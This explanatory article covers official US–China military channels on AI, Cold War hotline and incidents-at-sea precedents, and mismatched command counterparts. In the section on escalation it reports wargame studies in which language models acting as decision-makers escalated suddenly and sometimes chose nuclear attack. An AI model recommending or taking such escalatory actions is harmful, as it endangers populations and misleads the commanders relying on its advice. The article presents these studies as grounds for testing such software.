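# Official military-to-military dialogue on AI between rival armed forces

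## What military channels between rivals are, and how AI came onto their agenda

Military-to-military channels are standing official contacts between the armed forces or defence ministries of two or more states. Rival states keep them so their officers can ask what the other side's forces are doing, agree how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and get a message through in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union used several during the Cold War, and the United States has several with China today. Others have connected the United States with Russia, NATO with Russia, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

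The American and Chinese armed forces are both putting AI into weapons and command systems. As of late 2026, however, political leaders have done most of the public talking about AI between the two countries. The US and Chinese presidents have made statements about it, and the US treasury secretary pressed for a channel for warnings about AI incidents. When the two militaries met in November 2026, officials did not mention AI in their accounts of the meeting.

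### Five kinds of channel

The contacts differ in what goes into them and what comes out.

- Leaders' summits take in whatever the heads of state choose to raise, and produce statements that officials below them then have to carry out.
- Defence policy talks, such as the annual US–China Defense Policy Coordination Talks, take in questions and complaints about strategy and deployments, and usually produce a short public summary and a plan for further meetings.
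- Operational safety talks take in reports of close encounters between ships or aircraft, and produce rules of conduct and reviews of how well crews have followed them.
- Hotlines, which are dedicated links for urgent messages, take in a warning or a question from one side and produce a reply, provided that someone on the other side answers.
- Expert groups take in technical and conceptual problems, and produce shared vocabulary or recommendations for governments.

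Two meetings in November 2026 illustrate the routine. On 2 and 3 November, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington. This group deals with how the American and Chinese militaries reach each other in an emergency, so its work belongs in the same category as the hotlines. Cynthia Carras, the principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia at the US Department of War (called the Department of Defense until September 2025), met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. From 18 to 20 November, delegations from the two countries met in Shanghai under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a safety arrangement from 1998. They reviewed a year's experience with the two countries' rules for air and sea encounters and agreed on the agenda for their 2027 working groups, according to the Chinese navy's statement in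 Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

Outsiders know such meetings mainly through readouts, the short public summaries that each side issues separately. The two accounts of the Washington meeting overlap only partly. The U.S. Department of War's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) describes a discussion of additional crisis management channels and ways to communicate quickly. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Chen Xi, confirmed the meeting only on 13 November, in answer to a query. Chen said the two sides discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and how to avoid miscalculation, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). AI appears in neither account, but this is weak evidence that it was not discussed,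 because readouts run to a few sentences and both sides choose what goes into them.

All of these are official, or track-one, talks, in which serving officials speak for their governments. Unofficial, or track-two, talks bring together scholars, retired officers and other private experts. Qi Haotian, a scholar at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that American and Chinese experts have already met extensively in this way and that their meetings have had "tangible policy impact", but the paper gives no example of a policy that changed as a result. Private experts can explore ideas that a serving officer could not raise without instructions, but they cannot commit their governments to them.

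### How an AI error could lead to escalation

The security scholar Erica Lonergan, in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), lists a wide range of military uses for AI: intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous manoeuvre and routine office tasks. An error in office tasks mostly affects the military using the AI. Errors in other uses are more worrying to a rival because they could look like hostile acts.

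A workshop that OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted in 2023 led to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). The paper distinguishes between accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict. In an accident, the system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, leaders or operators make a tense situation worse by using a system inappropriately. Unintentional conflict, which neither side wants, may start because uncertainty about how algorithms will behave makes it harder for states to signal their intentions.

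Decision-support software gathers sensor data and reports and proposes options to a commander. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the US version, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, as having three stages (sense, make sense and act), with AI used mainly in the second. Such software could mistake a rival's exercise for preparation for an attack and rank a pre-emptive deployment first. A commander who is short of time might accept that ranking. The rival's officers, knowing nothing of the software, would see forces moving towards them and might move their own.

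Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues told five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers in a simulated world. The possible actions ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models took violent or nuclear actions in rare cases. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models, and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. Developers have since released far more capable systems. Rivera's models also made the decisions themselves, whereas decision-support software advises a person. The results are a good reason to test such software for a bias towards escalation, but they don't show how a real headquarters would behave.

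Target-recognition software labels objects in camera, radar or sonar data, and a false label can lead directly to a strike on the wrong object. Armed forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. Shoker and colleagues cite the many cases of militaries mistakenly firing on civilian aircraft. If the target belongs to a rival, the rival's commanders will know of the attack at once, but they may not learn for days, if ever, that a classifier mislabeled the target.

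Recognition software could be dangerous even if it never made a mistake, because better reconnaissance could allow the stronger of two nuclear powers to find and destroy the other's missiles before they were launched. A government that doubts whether its weapons would survive a first strike has a motive to fire early, a dilemma that Qi calls "use it or lose it". This would damage strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or fears that its rival does.

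Early-warning systems scan for signs of a missile attack. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. AI could sort the incoming signals faster than analysts can, but it could also classify a harmless event as a launch or accept false data planted by an intruder. A leader with minutes to decide might then order retaliation for an attack that never happened. Shoker and colleagues note that false alarms from older technology have come close to causing a nuclear exchange. A rule that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, such as the one the US and Chinese presidents endorsed in 2024, does not remove this danger, because a human can still act on a false warning. Qi similarly notes that AI enters a large system of people and machines at many places,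 so control over the final launch decision addresses only part of the problem.

Uncrewed systems are vehicles with no one aboard, either steered remotely or acting partly on their own. A drone might lose its navigation signal and fly towards a rival's warship. The ship's captain would have no pilot to radio and could not tell whether the drone was malfunctioning or following orders. If the captain shot it down, its owner would have to decide whether that was self-defence or an attack. Because no one had died, both sides might be readier to escalate, or might find it easier to let the matter drop. The sources do not show which effect is stronger. Qi worries that if both sides use fast automated systems, an isolated incident could grow into a confrontation before commanders have understood it.

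### Confidence-building and arms control

Talks can help with some of these dangers by letting officers ask what has happened and explain a fault. Specialists call such steps confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. Hotlines are one example. Shoker and colleagues also list invitations to observe military exercises, exchanges of data on troop movements and "rules of the road" for rival navies.

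An arms control agreement, by contrast, restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons, under the definition that Fujimoto and Benz adopt. The parties also need a way to check that others comply. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but permitted another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The two had different warhead configurations, so experts built equipment that could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. It caused little disruption and gave inspectors from both countries a physical reading they could trust.

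Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. A trained model is software, and the methods for examining its inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz cite further obstacles, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development, and the technology may change substantially during negotiations. They conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they urge AI researchers to start work on verification so that arms control becomes possible.

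The US–Chinese arrangements of 2026 do not limit either side's AI or provide for verification or enforcement, so Lonergan treats them as confidence-building measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their purpose in similar terms, as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Governments that would never accept a binding limit may accept a phone line because they can easily change or drop it, and a small measure can later grow into a formal rule. That ease of exit is also the main weakness, since a government can abandon a voluntary channel during the very crisis it was set up for. Qi adds that recognising a shared danger will not by itself stop two suspicious rivals from reacting to each other's deployments. Confidence-building has the narrower aim of keeping incidents from being misread, and it leaves that competition in place.

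### How AI reached the agenda

Governments first presented their views on military AI to an international audience. In a 2021 position paper, Chinese officials warned that AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. The US government followed in 2023 with a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, but neither document required American and Chinese officers to talk to each other.

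Direct exchange came from senior leaders. After the 2024 presidential statement on nuclear use, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an incident-notification arrangement in New York, and the presidents approved an AI incident channel days later. ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) listed that channel separately from faster work on military crisis communications.

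The September announcements also used different terms for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Chinese state media used "artificial intelligence" throughout its announcement of the same deal (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the older term across the US government (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), but the legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, whereas SI in recent US documents can mean quite ordinary software.

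The main dates are these:

- 1963: Washington and Moscow set up a direct link for crisis messages.
- 1972: The United States and the Soviet Union sign an agreement on preventing incidents at sea.
- 1998: The United States and China sign the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement.
- February 2022: The US–Russian Strategic Stability Dialogue breaks off.
- November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
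- February 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expires.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree on a government dialogue about AI.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree on an AI incident channel.
- 2–3 November 2026: The US–China crisis communications group meets in Washington.
- 19 November 2026: China, Russia and the United States promise a dialogue on nuclear risks.

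The last entry shows how a list of dates can mislead. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), as published by Xinhua, does not mention AI, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the leaders gave no time frame for their dialogue. Whether any of these events counts as military dialogue on AI depends on who, if anyone, named AI, in which channel, and whether anything changed afterwards. In the September agreement, the two presidents named AI at a summit, after preparatory work by a treasury secretary. It was still unclear on 17 November whether the agreement had changed anything. Public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*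 (2026).

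## What the Cold War channels exchanged and how well they worked

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to decide who would staff their channels and what a message would contain. Between 1963 and 1989 they made six arrangements for warning each other about missiles, ships, aircraft and nuclear accidents. Both Lonergan and Shoker et al. draw on this history when they discuss AI. Officials often sent a narrower range of messages over these channels than the channels' reputation suggests.

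### The 1963 hotline

In 1958, the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct link between the American president and the Soviet premier (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Leaders in both capitals were interested, but talks stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 showed how badly they needed a fast, reliable way to reach each other. Negotiators signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

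The hotline was a teletype link that carried only typed messages. Its planners feared that phone calls would lead to hasty decisions, outbursts of temper and mistranslation. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link was for use in "time of emergency", but the memorandum did not define an emergency or require anyone to reply. American officials wanted to reserve the link for military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation, according to *Hotline*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Soviet leaders used it more freely.

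The messages passed between heads of government, but the Pentagon ran the American end. A declassified Department of Defense memorandum, *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), describes the procedure. The main terminal was in the Pentagon's command centre, where staff tested the equipment and translated incoming messages. A backup terminal was in Maryland, and a third was in the White House. An outgoing message needed the president's approval, and the duty officer had to confirm with the White House that the text was genuine. Two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes. Each side wrote in its own language, and translating a Soviet message took the Americans about ten minutes. The Americans did not know how Soviet staff got a message from the terminal to Leonid Brezhnev, but it seemed to reach him very quickly.

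On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which were less vulnerable than cables. In early 1977 the satellite circuits worked reliably but were still not officially in service, and the primary and secondary circuits ran through transatlantic cables. The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added facsimile machines so that leaders could send maps and charts.

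### The hotline in the wars of 1967 and 1973

The line had carried little of substance before 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. That morning Premier Alexei Kosygin urged President Lyndon Johnson to use American influence on Israel to stop the fighting. The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts 20 messages by 10 June. Simon and Simon count 19 between the two leaders, plus a diplomatic telegram that the Americans resent over the hotline. According to the website The Liberty Incident, the line ended in the Pentagon when the first message arrived, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had it extended to the White House once he learned this. The Johnson Library's notes on Kosygin's original hotline message (1967) show that Johnson replied about an hour after McNamara had called him.

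On 6 June Johnson used the line to complain about Soviet press reports that the United States had taken part in the war. He pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. Soviet officials asked their naval crews in the Mediterranean, who confirmed Johnson's account, and the Soviet press dropped the charge. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the crews had reported, so American diplomats kept rebutting the accusation.

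Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack over the hotline, in the only exchange of the war that the American side began. Kosygin passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take action, "including military". The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop fighting, which it did that day.

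When the two men met two weeks later, Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the exchange and said it had helped them ease the situation. Kosygin turned down Johnson's suggestion of yearly summits, saying Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. A *Reader's Digest* article based on interviews with participants described the exchange less favorably, as a "war of nerves and of wills", according to JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968).

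Simon and Simon only partly accept Johnson's verdict. Soviet leaders did not use the hotline during more than three weeks of rising tension before the war. They then used it to share information, to threaten and, in the historians' view, to play for time. The hotline's speed also caused a problem. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had orders to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but they met too late for the answer to affect events. If the leaders' exchange had gone badly that morning, Kosygin would have had to decide without that information.

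The record for the 1973 Middle East war is much thinner. The official narrative reproduced in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* mentions that the line was used again that year but does not describe the messages. The Department of Defense noted in 1977 that former presidents had released information only about the 1967 exchanges. Simon and Simon know of 11 occasions when the hotline was used during the Cold War, but scholars can readily read the messages only from 1967. Any general claim that the hotline calmed crises therefore relies largely on evidence from one week that year.

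### Warnings of nuclear accidents

The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War came out of the first talks on limiting strategic arms. Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches and common action against attacks by third parties. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the Americans wanted notice of nuclear accidents, interference with warning systems and missile launches towards the other country. The agreement's notification duties largely followed the American list. Urgent messages were to go over the hotline, so its staff handled them.

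In 1976 officials agreed on a way to save time. They wrote six full messages in advance and gave each a short code, so that an operator had to send only a word and a number, with details to follow:

- ATOM 111: an accident or other unexplained incident may have set off a nuclear weapon.
- ATOM 222: missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects.
- ATOM 333: the sender has detected interference with its warning systems or their communications.
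- ATOM 444: a failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon off course, or may do so, in a direction that could alarm the other side.
- ATOM 555: the sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and asks the other side to clarify its actions.
- ATOM 666: an unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender wants to prevent a misreading of its own actions.

A government that received code 222, 333 or 555 had to send back relevant information urgently. For the other three codes, it could decide what to share.

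The 1971 agreement left out missile launches that did not head towards the other country. It also gave neither side a way to check the other's reports, so each had to rely on the other to report its accidents honestly.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement and its annual review

The Soviet Navy grew quickly in the 1960s and began to challenge American ships around the world. Crews on both sides bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and pretended to attack. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to FAS. On 25 May, a Soviet bomber flew close to the carrier USS *Essex* several times, then crashed in the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. Alberque and colleagues describe this as the moment when the confrontations reached a crisis, but the American proposal was already two months old, and Moscow did not accept it until November 1970. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty,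 U.S.–Soviet* reports that naval staffs then negotiated in two nine-day sessions, away from public attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The agreement mostly lists things that crews must not do. The retired navy lawyer Pedrozo (2012) goes through its articles in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. They must keep clear of ships launching aircraft or refuelling. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. The two sides exchanged signals between ships on the spot, issued public warnings three to five days before a dangerous activity, and sent protests through naval attachés.

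Soviet negotiators also wanted minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and the agreement uses general phrases such as "well clear" instead. The historian Moss notes in a U.S. Naval Institute article that Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances 45 years later. The agreement has little on submarines beyond a requirement that ships signal when they are exercising with a submerged one.

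Delegations from the American and Soviet navies met every year, alternately in Washington and Moscow, to discuss what had happened at sea. Vice Admiral John Weinel led the American side at the first review in May 1973. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), he told his officers to take no interest in secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to accept that the Russians might be right. An airline had mislaid the Soviet delegation's luggage, but when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel lied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The review led to a protocol that extended protection to non-military ships.

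The reviews became an effective way for the two sides to raise complaints. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a meeting, "those practices stopped". Soviet officers objected to how American pilots approached Soviet bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

In 1980, Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy had accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, successfully argued against delay, warning that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a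 breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement. The review was also where the Americans could seek redress for violations, and they now had several to raise.

The delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. In the following years American officials kept the meetings but cut back on hospitality, which let Washington show displeasure without losing the channel. Soviet visitors toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden store in Virginia.

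The Soviet Navy had its own reason to continue. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought it valued the agreement because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. In 1980, Soviet naval officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. This attachment to the agreement mattered again in September 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then obstructed American and Japanese recovery operations. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and the harassment ended. At the 1984 review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegation eager to restore confidence.

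Alberque and colleagues believe that having naval officers run the agreement also helped to shield it from politics. That protection is imperfect, as they report that no review took place in 1994, 2004 or 2014. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) adds 2020, when the pandemic prevented one.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, but no navy records. Winkler also reports a substantial fall over the first decade. But the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book, mentions just over 300 reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces since 1972. The book covers events up to 2016, so that averages about seven a year. The two counts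 must be based on different definitions of an incident, so the drop from 100 to 40 is best taken as a rough indication.

Other changes besides the agreement may have contributed to the fall in incidents by 1974. Moss, drawing on Winkler's earlier work, links the incidents of the 1960s to the Soviet naval build-up and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together. The United States withdrew its forces from Vietnam in 1973. Relations between the two governments had also improved, and admirals may have told their captains to be careful for that reason alone. New international collision rules cannot explain the fall, because they took effect only in 1977.

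Particular cases provide better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. Lehman could name practices that had changed because of the reviews. But in February 1988, Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea despite the agreement. The Soviet captains were enforcing their government's claim that foreign warships needed permission to enter its territorial waters. The dispute was about where ships could sail, and the two governments settled it with a joint statement on the law in September 1989.

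### The agreements of 1987 to 1989

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers grew out of a November 1983 proposal by a group in the US Congress for "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow, which would offer a reliable channel in an emergency as well as routine exchanges. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to study the idea in 1985, and their governments signed an agreement in September 1987. Translators and technical experts staff the centres, which exchange notifications required by other agreements. In practice the centres mainly handle this routine work rather than crises. They therefore get regular use in calm periods, which the hotline did not, and both countries still have them.

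On 31 May 1988 the two governments signed an agreement to announce missile launches through the centres. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice contains the planned date, launch area and impact area, and is valid for four days. Negotiators first discussed this as part of a strategic arms treaty, then separated it so that it would not have to wait for the rest of the treaty. The agreement left out shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries, so it did not cover the Norwegian research rocket that Russian officers mistook for an American submarine-launched missile in 1995. Alberque and colleagues know of no disruption in the exchange of notices between Washington and Moscow since 1988.

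The *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1989), signed in Moscow on 12 June, extended rules of conduct from navies to the armed forces as a whole. It deals with four activities: straying into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, hampering forces in agreed caution areas, and interfering with command networks in ways that could cause harm. Commanders on the spot are to contact each other by radio or signals, and a joint military commission reviews how the rules are working. The agreement covers what one side's forces do to the other's, so it does not require a military to report a fault in its own equipment that has not yet affected anyone.

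### Do these precedents carry over to AI?

A missile launch is a single event with a date, a starting point and a place of impact, so the 1988 notice fits on a short form. A notification agreement for AI would be hard to write because a military can copy or alter a targeting program in an afternoon, and two governments would have to agree on which changes were large enough to report. This difficulty matters less for rules of conduct, because the 1972 agreement never required anyone to count or inspect ships, and a ban on simulated attacks can apply to a vessel whether a person or software is steering it.

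Hidden AI malfunctions are a harder problem. When a Soviet ship shouldered an American one, both crews saw it, so the next review could start from a shared event. After an AI error, the rival may see only the resulting troop movements, and the software's owner may not know the cause either.

The 1971 accidents agreement is a closer precedent for AI than the naval one, because it covered events inside one side's own systems, including unexplained ones. The 1976 codes let a government ask about a strange event, or admit to one, before anyone understood it. Similar messages about AI would not require either side to reveal its software. But the Department of Defense memorandum describes only the procedure and gives no example of a code in use, so there is little basis for judging how honestly governments would report.

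The two navies also had more in common than the forces that would discuss AI today. Both operated around the world and wanted free passage through the oceans. Pedrozo, who helped negotiate the separate US–China maritime arrangement of 1998, argued that a copy of the 1972 agreement would fail with China. The United States and China disagree about military activity in coastal waters, and most of the harassment he described came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. He also argued that China's navy was too weak for a partnership of equals, but that argument is much weaker now that China has aircraft carriers in service, which it did not when he wrote. His point about who an agreement covers is more relevant to AI, because private companies lead its development and officers could exchange messages about a system that neither military had built.

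Success at sea also depended on self-control. According to a paper published by the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), the 1972 agreement relied on ship commanders to restrain themselves. An admiral can order a captain to stop a dangerous manoeuvre, but engineers have to build restraint into an autonomous vehicle and test it beforehand. In 1967 a reply within an hour was also soon enough, whereas two automated systems could react to each other many times in that hour.

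Those who favour the precedent can answer that it mainly shows how rivals can cooperate, whatever weapons are involved. Officers who deeply distrusted each other agreed on a few fixed procedures and kept using them after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and shot down a Korean airliner. Alberque and colleagues find that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. In 2000, for example, Washington and Moscow agreed to open a joint centre for sharing early-warning data, to be staffed by 16 Americans and 19 Russians, but disputes over missile defence, funding and liability kept it from opening. By that standard, a short list of agreed warning messages about AI has better prospects than an exchange of technical data.

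The case against applying this record to AI is that the successful agreements addressed dangers both sides had already experienced. American and Soviet leaders had lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and their ships had collided at sea. No publicly known military crisis between the United States and China has started with an AI failure, so each government may see more risk in admitting a fault to its rival than in keeping quiet. The Cold War record offers good models for the form of a warning and for a yearly meeting of practitioners, but much less reason to expect a military to report an AI failure that its rival has not noticed.

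## Who sits across the table: mismatched counterparts and the choice of venue

When American and Soviet warships had a dangerous encounter, admirals from both navies discussed it at their next annual review. American and Chinese counterparts are harder to match because each country divides command, policy and technical knowledge among different offices. An American official may face a Chinese officer who has a similar title but a different job. Since 2024 the two governments have also discussed AI through diplomats and finance officials, who do not command forces.

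### How the two command systems differ

American military orders go from the president to the secretary of war (formerly secretary of defense) and then to the heads of regional commands. The Indo-Pacific Command, based in Hawaii, controls US forces across most of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president and the secretary but commands no troops. A civilian policy office under the secretary drafts strategy and runs most of the regular talks with foreign militaries.

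China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party and are commanded by its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission's Joint Staff Department plans operations and passes on orders, and five theatre commands control the forces in their own regions. The defence ministry is outside this chain of command. The minister receives foreign visitors and speaks for the military at international conferences, but cannot give orders to its forces. Some ministers have also had a seat on the commission, which gave them a voice in its decisions. Dong Jun, a former navy commander, had no seat when he became minister in December 2023.

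The commission has its own Office for International Military Cooperation, which Xi set up in a January 2016 reorganisation. Its officers meet the Americans at the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks and in the crisis communications group. They know the relationship well and report to the body that holds real power, but they must refer any decision upwards.

Each American office therefore has only an imperfect Chinese counterpart. The defence secretary's formal counterpart is the defence minister. In 2021 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, tried to speak to Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, but the Chinese side offered the minister instead. The offer followed protocol, since ministers normally meet ministers, but Austin wanted to talk to someone who, like him, was in a military chain of command.

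The chairman of the Joint Chiefs has a closer match in the chief of the Joint Staff Department. The Indo-Pacific commander has more than one counterpart, because China's Southern Theatre Command covers the South China Sea and its Eastern Theatre Command covers Taiwan. A good working relationship with the Southern commander would be of limited use in a crisis run by the Eastern commander.

AI fits none of these pairs. The people who know how a military's AI systems behave seldom lead delegations. They work in procurement offices, research institutes and technology companies. The main meetings since late 2023 illustrate the difficulty.

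| Date and place | American side | Chinese side | Who could order forces | Who held a technology post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, by video | General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | General Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department | Liu, on the commission's behalf | Neither |
| January 2024, Washington | Michael Chase, deputy assistant secretary of defense | Major General Song Yanchao, Office for International Military Cooperation | Neither | Neither |
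| May 2024, Geneva | Tarun Chhabra, White House; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, foreign ministry | Neither | Chhabra and Center |
| May 2024, Singapore | Lloyd Austin, defense secretary | Dong Jun, defence minister | Austin | Neither |
| August 2024, Beijing | Jake Sullivan, national security adviser | General Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the commission | Zhang | Neither, though Zhang had once run weapons development |
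| September 2024, by video | Admiral Samuel Paparo, Indo-Pacific Command | General Wu Yanan, Southern Theatre Command | Both, in their own regions | Neither |
| October 2025, Kuala Lumpur | Pete Hegseth, secretary of war | Dong Jun, defence minister | Hegseth | Neither |
| September 2026, New York | Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | He Lifeng, vice premier | Neither | Neither |
| November 2026, Washington | Cynthia Carras, principal director for China | Senior Colonel Wang Wei, Office for International Military Cooperation | Neither | Neither |
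| November 2026, Shenzhen | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping | Both | Neither |

Paparo and Wu both had daily control of ships and aircraft, so they could have acted within minutes on a warning about a stray drone, but they would have needed a specialist to tell them whether its software had failed. Chhabra and Center understood the technology, but they would have had to pass any warning to the Pentagon. Technical staff may have attended some of the defence meetings, since delegations include advisers and short readouts rarely list them, but they did not lead any.

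### The sanctions on Li Shangfu

A legal dispute made the mismatch worse between March and October 2023. In September 2018 the State Department had sanctioned the Equipment Development Department, which buys the Chinese military's weapons, and its director, Li Shangfu. The Chinese agency had bought Su-35 fighters and S-400 air defence equipment from Russia's state arms exporter, and a 2017 US law penalised large deals of that kind. The sanctions froze any property Li had in the United States and barred him from getting a US visa.

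Li became defence minister in March 2023. American officials said the sanctions did not stop Austin from meeting him on official business. Chinese officials treated the sanctions as an insult that Washington had to lift before any meeting, and they turned down Austin's request for one at a security conference in Singapore that June. The two men shook hands at a dinner but held no talks.

The sanctions were an obstacle, but they do not fully explain the lack of contact. China had suspended several military channels in August 2022, seven months before Li took office, and it refused a call from Austin in February 2023, when Li's predecessor was still minister. China's legislature removed Li in October 2023, so the two governments no longer had to settle which of them would give way on the sanctions. Senior military talks resumed after Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November to restart them. Li's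 removal and the presidents' agreement came too close together to separate their effects.

Li was also better prepared than most defence ministers to discuss military technology, because he was an aerospace engineer who had directed a satellite launch centre and later run weapons procurement. His procurement work led to the sanctions that made him hard for Americans to meet.

### Removals in the Chinese high command

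The 2022 party congress produced a commission of Xi and six generals, including Li. The party expelled Li for corruption in June 2024, and in October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman, and Miao Hua, who ran the military's political work. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. By the end of that month, Zhang Shengmin was the only one of the six generals who had not been removed or put under investigation.

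Zhang Youxia was the general who had met Sullivan in Beijing, and Liu had spoken with Brown, so the Americans lost two of their most useful contacts on the same day. They had lost a contact this way before. In August 2017 Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed an agreement on regular talks between the two joint staffs with Fang Fenghui, his Chinese counterpart. Fang lost his post within weeks, and a military court later sentenced him to life in prison.

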